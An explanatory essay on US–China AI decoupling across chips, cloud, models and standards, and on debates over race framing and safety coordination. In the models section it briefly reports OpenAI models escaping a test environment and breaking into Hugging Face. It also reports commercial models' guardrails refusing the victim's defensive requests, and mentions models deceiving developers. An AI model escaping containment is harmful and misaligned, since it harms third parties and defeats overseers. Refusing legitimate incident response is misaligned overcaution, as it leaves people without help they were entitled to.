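# AI safety researchers on whether separate US and Chinese AI stacks help or harm coordination

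## What a split AI stack is and how far it has gone

An AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on: chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud services that rent them out, models, the applications people use, and the technical standards that connect these layers. The United States and China used to rely on largely the same suppliers. Since 2022 they have been separating, the United States mainly through export controls (government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad) and China mainly through a campaign to make the same things at home. This process is usually called decoupling. If it were completed, the result would be a split stack, also known as bifurcation, in which a US-led stack and a China-led stack would share few suppliers, tools or standards.

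People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI follow the split closely because the most capable models come from the US and China, and a serious agreement on safety would need both countries. They disagree on whether the split makes such an agreement easier or harder. How far the two stacks have separated varies a good deal from layer to layer.

The supply chain also includes layers beneath chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, counts eight layers, from minerals and electricity to robots, phones and apps. It scores the United States, its partners and China on each layer by market share, which measures their strength but not how far their stacks have separated. At the bottom of the stack there is still only one supply chain, and China holds most of it. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical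 minerals and produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cable that AI data centres use in bulk, so American data centres rely on Chinese suppliers.

### Chips

If the split in chips were complete, each side would design, manufacture and buy its own AI processors, memory and chipmaking tools, and neither could cut off the other's supply.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits have tightened since, though "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into licensing tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025,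 after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. Officials began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026. The chips are made in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States on the way to China so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few of the chips arrived. In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible. The first H200s entered China in August under case-by-case import licences from Beijing, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance,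 thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China.

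The split widened even though American policy loosened. US controls had started the decoupling, but by 2026 the Chinese government was holding back chips that its own companies wanted to buy.

It could do so partly because Chinese substitutes had improved. Chinese-made processors had passed half of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Huawei, the telecoms company at the centre of the Chinese effort, sells its Ascend chips in large linked systems. Its flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's comparable system for the same computing power, according to figures that Goujon and colleagues use. The next generation of chips, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia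 AI chip reign* (2026).

It is very uncertain how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million in 2027 under pessimistic assumptions about how many dies are faulty, and for more than 6 million under optimistic ones. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Each Ascend also needs high-bandwidth memory. Three South Korean and American firms supply nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the United States bars them from selling it to China. CXMT, a Chinese producer, aims to mass-produce its own in 2026 but has not yet shown that it can.

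The US and China have largely separated in chip sales, but China's chip factories still depend on foreign equipment. Foreign toolmakers hold about three quarters of the Chinese market. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press Dutch and Japanese firms to stop servicing controlled machines already installed in China.

### Data centres and cloud

At the cloud layer, a split would mean that American and Chinese companies did not rent computing power from each other. The United States already has far more of it than China. American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues also cite an estimate that in April 2025 the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 15%.

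Chinese developers narrowed that gap by renting computing power abroad. The older controls restricted where chips could be sent but not who could use them remotely, so a company in Shanghai could train a model on Nvidia chips in a third country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. At the H200's published speed, that is roughly 760 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. Networked sites count together towards the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers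 above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

If the government enforces the rule strictly, the rule will close one of the largest remaining links between the two stacks, but it is too early to know whether that will happen. In the official announcement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes the chips as "super intelligence" technology, but the US administration has used that term for all AI since September 2026. In the literature on AI risk, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

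### Models and applications

If AI models were split, people on each side would neither run the other's models nor learn from them. This has hardly happened, mostly because Chinese companies publish so many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Goujon and colleagues, Chinese models accounted for 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and American models for 31%.

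American companies also use Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, in part by sending its engineers' routine work to Chinese models by default. Later, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The hacked company first turned to commercial models for help, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it ran on its own machines.

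Chinese developers also depend on American technology. Some use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often an American model. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months on one composite index. Nobody outside the companies can say how much longer that lag would be without American chips and model outputs.

Applications look more divided, because people use Chinese AI apps mainly in China and a few emerging markets. ChatGPT's app had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao was second with 324 million.

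### Standards

Standards are shared technical rules, such as how a phone connects to a mast or how a laboratory runs a test. A split would mean that one side's equipment did not work with the other's, or that one side did not accept the other's test results.

The clearest evidence comes from wireless networks, which will connect AI to factories and vehicles. China and the US-led group each largely keep the other's equipment suppliers out of their home markets, but the split over radio spectrum is less clear. China has set aside the upper part of the 6 GHz band for mobile broadband, and Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled in 2025 that they would do the same. The United States gives the whole band to Wi-Fi, and among other major markets only Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia do the same. Several American allies in Europe thus buy American chips but lean towards the Chinese plan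 for spectrum. This does not concern AI safety directly, but it suggests that a split in chips need not lead to the same split in standards.

### China's export controls of October 2026

Until recently, most controls on AI ran in one direction, from the US towards China. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry (MOST) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their export catalogue. Their *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025, in translation) lists technologies that may not be exported and a larger number that may be exported subject to restrictions. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*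 (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. It would also ban exports of AI systems for generating and mutating malicious code.

The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, though installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. The commerce ministry has promised near-immediate automatic licences for open-source releases and for work on international standards, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain.

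On these terms, the draft would leave the model layer mostly shared but give Beijing the legal means to close it. Chinese officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and public comments closed on 15 November.

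The ministry defended the draft partly on safety grounds, saying it would keep dangerous cyber tools from hostile groups and keep AI under human control. That may be sincere, and a joint safety agreement might well include a ban on exporting automated malware, so the same measure can serve a common interest while deepening the split.

### Three levels of coordination

"Coordination" covers arrangements that require very different things of the two governments. The least demanding is exchanging warnings, where one government tells the other that a model has escaped control or that an attack is not deliberate. This requires a working channel and some agreement on what counts as an incident, but not common suppliers. Decoupling did not prevent the two countries from working on such a channel in the autumn of 2026, the same season as China's draft controls and the American cloud rule. AsiaOne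 reports that they had set it up in September, while PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) describes it as still in progress.

Sharing tests and standards is more demanding, because each side has to be able to run the other's tests and believe that a result means the same thing in both countries. Open-weight models help, since an American laboratory can download a Chinese model and examine it without asking permission. Laboratories would lose that access if the split reached the model layer.

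Binding limits on AI development are the hardest form of coordination, because each side would want verification, or a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Without it, either side could fear breakout, in which the other abandons the deal, perhaps in secret, to gain an advantage before anyone could respond. The split plausibly matters most for these limits, partly because chips from a Chinese factory leave no sales records with an American company to check. But the split might also make a government more willing to sign, since one that makes its own chips has less reason to fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off.

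### Racing and splitting are separate views

Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side must win, often goes with support for separate US and Chinese stacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants democracies to hold a secure lead, holds both views.

David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wants the United States to win a race by keeping the world, China included, on American chips. On this view, a sales ban gives Huawei a captive market and the revenue to catch up. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case with a more obvious commercial interest, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The plan needs a willing buyer, and the chips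 in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing no longer is one. Sacks's supporters could answer that the offer came three years too late, after China had learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers, and the H200 episode fits either reading.

Others favour both chip controls and joint safety rules. They see a lead in chips as a source of time or bargaining power for reaching an agreement. Both governments may be moving towards a similar combination. Goujon and colleagues observe that Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, has pushed Washington and Beijing towards common rules for releasing such models while strengthening American calls for tighter controls on China.

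The question is whether separate American and Chinese stacks make it easier or harder for the two countries to warn each other of danger, share tests and standards, and hold each other to limits on AI.

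## The case for a coalition of democracies with a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States and China can agree on AI safety, but only once the United States and its allies have clearly won the race to superintelligence. He made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 165-page essay published in June 2024. Most of the argument is in two chapters, "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project".

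### Why the lead comes first

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in AI could be as large a military advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap between the two sides at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military research into a few years, because it would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. A lead of this size, which writers on AI risk call a decisive strategic advantage, might even let its holder find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

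He also thinks China could win. He expects electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips do, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. Once China's leaders took the technology seriously, they could therefore outbuild the United States. He considered security at American AI companies so poor that Chinese spies could also steal the key algorithms or copy a finished model.

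He thinks an early treaty would not remove the danger, because a country could gain too much by secretly breaking it. He contrasts nuclear disarmament to very low levels with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If either had cheated and built more, the other could still have retaliated, so cheating gained little. Disarmament to very low levels would be much more fragile, because a country that secretly built a small arsenal could suddenly threaten everyone else. Fast technological change also makes disarmament fragile, and he cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a case where disarmament reduced stability. If a few months' head start in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could let one country dominate the rest.

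The strength of this argument depends on how soon the other side would notice cheating. If it could spot a crash programme within weeks, and the cheating side needed a year to turn its head start into military dominance, it would have time to respond. Aschenbrenner rates the chances of a good enough treaty as slim, but does not discuss detection in these chapters.

So he relies on the United States having a lead. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. With a two-month lead, the United States would have to race through it. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move computing power from making models more capable to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

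### The coalition and its offer

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to pull the leading American AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. The close allies he names as joining it are Britain, home of Google DeepMind; Japan and South Korea, for their part in the chip supply chain; and NATO members, for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else unless both consented.

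The coalition would offer all other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on military uses. The coalition would make China this offer once it was clear that the United States was going to win, and would guarantee to stay out of China's internal affairs.

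Aschenbrenner says this is how the world handled nuclear weapons and the only approach that has worked, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 asked countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, while the Soviet Union, America's main rival, kept its arsenal and helped draft the text. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the main rival to give up the weapon. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) adds that states could control uranium and plutonium, but anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can copy them endlessly.

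### What he says about chips, and what he implies

Aschenbrenner supports policies that together would split chips and data centres, though he never discusses a split stack as such. He calls the American chip controls "an incredibly prescient move", wants the big training clusters in the United States rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", and likes the idea of the allies controlling the whole supply chain.

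Yet his argument depends little on chips. By 2024 China could make them on a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he thought that was enough. He reckoned that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance. But manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5% of the cost of an Nvidia chip, so a country willing to spend could absorb much higher factory costs. Laboratory security matters most to him because he expected better algorithms to keep America ahead, and thought they might soon improve performance as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger would.

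He therefore most needs separation between researchers, with secure sites, constant monitoring of staff and tight limits on who learns what. These measures would also make laboratories harder for foreigners to inspect, which is a problem for a plan that ends in an agreement. The split would be temporary, though. If China took the final offer, it would drop its own superintelligence project and use what the coalition shared, leaving a single frontier stack under American leadership.

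### Amodei's entente and Anthropic's two scenarios

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, backed a similar strategy in 2024. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark says Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, call it the "entente". Tegmark considers it fundamentally flawed even for people who care only about American national security.

Anthropic published *2028*, a fuller version of this argument, on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. The paper describes two futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, stopped Chinese firms from distilling American models, and sold American AI around the world, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts now,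 but thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead. It also worries that close competition would push companies on both sides to skip safety work, and points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

Anthropic disagrees with Aschenbrenner about chips. In its view, talent, data and algorithms count for little without computing power, partly because finding better algorithms takes so much of it. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2027 figure is uncertain, because Goujon and colleagues' estimates of Huawei's output that year differ by a factor of five. Still, if Anthropic is right, a split in chips creates the lead, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks it only helps.

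Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue, which is probably more realistic. But Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China accepting that it has lost and agreeing to negotiate, and Anthropic leaves out this step. It says only that a large lead would give the United States leverage.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding's main objection is that if AI takes even ten years to change armies, the controls have time to backfire by helping China build its own chip industry. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications and logistics. The objection is weaker if AI research is about to speed itself up. Ding thinks this is possible but doubts the effects will spread quickly through whole economies. Ding also calls the idea of two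 complete national stacks fanciful, since American firms such as the search company Perplexity use Chinese models.

Both advocates have money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that could profit from the policies in his essay, as Dubach notes.

### How large the lead is

Estimates from 2026 all put China's lag well under two years. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

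In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at coding the visible parts of websites, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

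Government testers were less impressed by Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the latest frontier systems at hacking tasks, which matter more than web design for a military advantage. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

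Some analysts compare test scores instead. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state newspaper China Daily put the figure at about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages do not convert into months, and two models near the top of a test can differ greatly in ability even when their scores are close.

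Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that most Western experts still put the US lead at around six months in late September. The lead may have started to grow since then. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) raised the prospect of a nine-month gap as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

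A six-month lead is a quarter of what Aschenbrenner considers healthy, and a single six-month delay for safety would use it up. Six months may be a bigger advantage than it used to be, since AI now advances faster and, as TheZvi puts it, "the months are denser now". But that also means each month of delay gives up more of an advantage than it used to.

### What has happened to his forecasts

Dubach found that the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had mostly held up as of May 2026, including the prediction that electricity would become the main limit on new data centres. That weakens an early objection from Kannegieter, who thought human-level AI by 2027 unlikely and warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that leaders who believed in such a deadline could justify almost anything to win.

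Aschenbrenner's political forecasts had been inaccurate. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AI together. Washington had authorised the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to firms in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and American companies were building a giant data centre in the Emirates, which is close to what he had warned against. Chip controls on China had loosened, though the November rule on overseas data centres has since tightened them.

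Some things moved in the direction he expected. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) records that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work). He also predicted that Washington would grow sombre about AI around 2026 or 2027. Volz and Metz report that by September 2026 some observers were comparing the meeting between Trump and Xi to Cold War nuclear diplomacy. Several of his deadlines run to 2028, so the coalition could still appear, but there was little sign of it by late 2026.

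### Would the lead buy safety?

The American companies have not merged, which matters because Aschenbrenner himself doubts that separate companies would use a lead to work on safety. He writes that they would have to coordinate and that competition could push them all to race. An American company that stopped for six months would lose its place to a domestic rival well before a Chinese company caught up.

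OpenAI's record is discouraging too. The company promised 20% of its computing power to a team that included Aschenbrenner and worked on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024 and, according to Dubach, effectively abandoned the promise.

A government project could at least order everyone to stop, but it might not, since it would exist to beat China. Dubach thinks wartime secrecy and speed would make the project worse at handling models that deceive their developers, a problem researchers have documented mostly since Aschenbrenner wrote. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes him for never properly considering a pause.

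Ding doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the version where each team knows only its own progress, extra competitors make a race more dangerous when the teams' capability is low but less dangerous when it is high. I would not put much weight on such an abstract model, but it undercuts the assumption that fewer competitors always means more caution.

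### Would China wait for the offer?

If Chinese leaders believed that falling behind meant permanent domination, their best time to act would be just before the American lead became secure. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and writes in a footnote that each side will want to disable the other's clusters before it is too late. In response, he proposes defending the data centres and making the offer once victory is clear.

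By then China would have spent months watching its chances shrink. It would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a coalition able to destroy its nuclear forces, and Aschenbrenner describes nothing outside the coalition that would enforce that promise. A smaller lead would frighten China less but leave less time for safety work. The plan needs a lead long enough for the coalition to slow down but not so threatening that China attacks first, and he gives no reason to think such a lead exists.

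China has so far been willing to talk without facing the 12-to-24-month US lead that Anthropic wants. CAISI estimated the lead at eight months in May 2026, the month Trump and Xi agreed to restart a government dialogue on AI that had lapsed after one meeting in 2024. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and that China wanted to discuss guardrails for the same reason. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) instead describes Washington as having publicly accepted China as a peer. The proposed agenda was modest, mainly keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and hopes for a serious accord were still low in September. Aschenbrenner could reply that talks about terrorists don't require either side to give up its place in the race, which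 no government has yet offered to do.

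## The case against race framing, and the evidence from China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has written about the dangers of describing AI development as a race since 2018. While Aschenbrenner takes the race as given and asks how democracies can win it, Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is running the race Washington describes. He worries that the United States could start one by acting as if it were already happening.

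Ó hÉigeartaigh's early position was fairly mild. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of a race and an actual race could each create risks, such as developers cutting corners on safety or a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk reflected something real, since China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation.

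He has since become blunter and now calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In 2026 he wrote a paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell on how technology companies have used the race story. Liu drew on it for an article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article makes three claims that need different evidence: that China is not racing for superintelligence as Washington supposes, that saying it is could make it do so, and that the race story weakens regulation and cooperation. A reader can accept the third claim and still reject the first.

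### What China says it wants

The main evidence about China's aims is its AI+ Initiative. This is the most comprehensive statement of the country's national AI strategy, and it never mentions superintelligence or AGI. The initiative aims to spread AI to as many industries as possible, mostly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, does say that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but Liu reads this as cautious and uncommitted. Liu also thinks a serious state project to build AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted attempt to do so.

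Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Kyle Chan, still describes Chinese developers as racing, but in different directions from American ones, such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think AGI would need a body.

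The obvious objection is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Liu answers that they spend far less on it than American companies do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is weak evidence of what the companies want, because they have less capital and cannot buy enough advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for them given those limits. If scarcity explains their restraint, fully separating the US and Chinese stacks could end it, since China would then have a large supply of its own chips. Chinese developers would not start far behind, either. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven with formidable systems.

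Government policy can change as well. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI event, for the first time in July 2026. In October, Beijing drafted export controls to guard the most sensitive AI, which fits poorly with the idea that Chinese leaders see AI as a new kind of electricity. Neither event is evidence of a state race to superintelligence, but AI+ is a less reliable guide to Chinese leaders' aims in 2028 than to their aims when they wrote it.

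Aschenbrenner's argument does not require China to be racing today. He expects Chinese leaders to recognize the importance of superintelligence later and then move fast. Evidence about their present aims undermines the claim that the race is already on, but it only shows that Aschenbrenner's prediction has not come true yet.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

One argument against race framing is that it is self-fulfilling. American officials believe that China is racing, so they speed up and try to hold China back. Chinese officials conclude from this that the United States wants to dominate them. They then spend more and become more secretive, which American officials take as proof that China is racing. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when Americans feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and built more missiles to close it.

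According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

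The chip controls of October 2022 are the best test so far. Biden administration officials imposed them partly because they thought that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance, and the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Race thinking in Washington therefore helped to split the stack. But China was reacting to the policy, which would have hurt its companies however the Americans had justified it. It responded by seeking self-sufficiency in chips, and no known Chinese crash programme for superintelligence has followed. The argument that race framing is self-fulfilling is also in tension with the claim that the race is a fiction, because the stronger the argument is, the sooner the race will become real.

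A related criticism of Aschenbrenner comes from international relations. Scholars speak of "securitisation" when leaders present something as a threat to survival and their audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. Governments tend to turn to secrecy and military strength when the threat is presented as one to the nation, but are more likely to consider mutual restraint when it is presented as one to humanity. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, compared ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that great powers tended not to deal successfully with threats to everyone when those threats were framed mainly in terms of national survival. After 1945, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to an arms race.

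The critic who faulted Aschenbrenner for never properly considering a pause applied this finding to *Situational Awareness*. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it calls the race with China an "existential" danger more often than it calls AI itself one. The critic also doubts that officials running such a project would ever slow down, because they would keep seeing a race whether or not there was one.

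The causation in this historical pattern may partly run the other way, though. Governments probably talk about national survival most when their interests really conflict, as they did over the atomic bomb, and cooperation would have been hard in those cases whatever language they used. Counting words also can't establish whether China is a threat.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of advocates of racing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between the great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, racing is a mistake even if Ó hÉigeartaigh has misjudged China.

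### What the story does to regulation and cooperation

There is strong evidence that American companies use the race framing to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer.

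It is harder to say how much difference the race story made. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the bill's opponents had other arguments too, and companies with this much money would surely have lobbied against regulation even without the China argument.

Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington published the Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it suggests that race framing can hurt safety advocates in China in ways Americans would rarely see.

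In a more public example from September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei is also one of the best-known supporters of chip controls on China, which gave Chinese officials an easy reason to suspect a trick, though they might have rejected the proposal anyway. Despite the race talk, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Trump said after the summit that he still meant to outpace China.

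Ó hÉigeartaigh does not argue against every kind of decoupling. The article based on his joint paper lists export controls among the policies that the race story helped win support for, but does not call for lifting them. It also describes Nvidia and David Sacks using the same story to argue for the opposite policy, saying that America wins by selling its chips abroad. A government could drop the race language and still restrict chips, for instance to keep them from the Chinese military. If the language is what harms coordination, separate stacks might do little harm as long as nobody presented them as a fight for supremacy. That would be difficult after 2022, because Chinese officials have seen the controls and the rhetoric arrive together.

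### Concordia AI and its evidence

Even if China is not racing for superintelligence, it could still be a poor partner on safety. Concordia AI publishes the most regular account in English of what Chinese officials, researchers and companies are doing on AI safety. It also hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, and in 2025 it wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the institutions it reports on. Ng, who heads its work on international governance, told Liu that the race framing crowds out better policy. Concordia therefore has some interest in showing that China takes safety seriously, and its evidence is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's side of the argument. But its newsletter also reports plenty of unflattering findings.

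Concordia AI has published *State of AI Safety in China* reports since 2023, most recently in July 2026. For the spring 2024 edition, it collected papers on frontier AI safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, and put the list in a database with its selection method so that outsiders can check its choices. The number of papers does not measure their quality, and it depends on what Concordia considers relevant to safety. In 2024 much of the work was on robustness, or keeping models reliable when someone tries to trick them. Researchers had begun to test whether models seek power or help with chemical or biological weapons, but had done less work on understanding what happens inside large models.

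### What has changed since 2024

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. In the 2024 report, Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month, averaged over six months. It counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is almost a fourfold rise, but comparing a single month with an average is unreliable, and AI research in general has grown too. The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28.

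Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten. Little independent work happens outside such institutions. The writer Nick Corvino says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", and foreign charities can pay for work there only by registering an office or going through a Chinese partner. American and European AI safety research developed largely on private donations, which gave researchers some freedom to criticise companies and governments. Their Chinese counterparts mostly work for institutions that depend on the state. As a result, they may have better access to officials but less freedom to say publicly that China is breaking an agreement.

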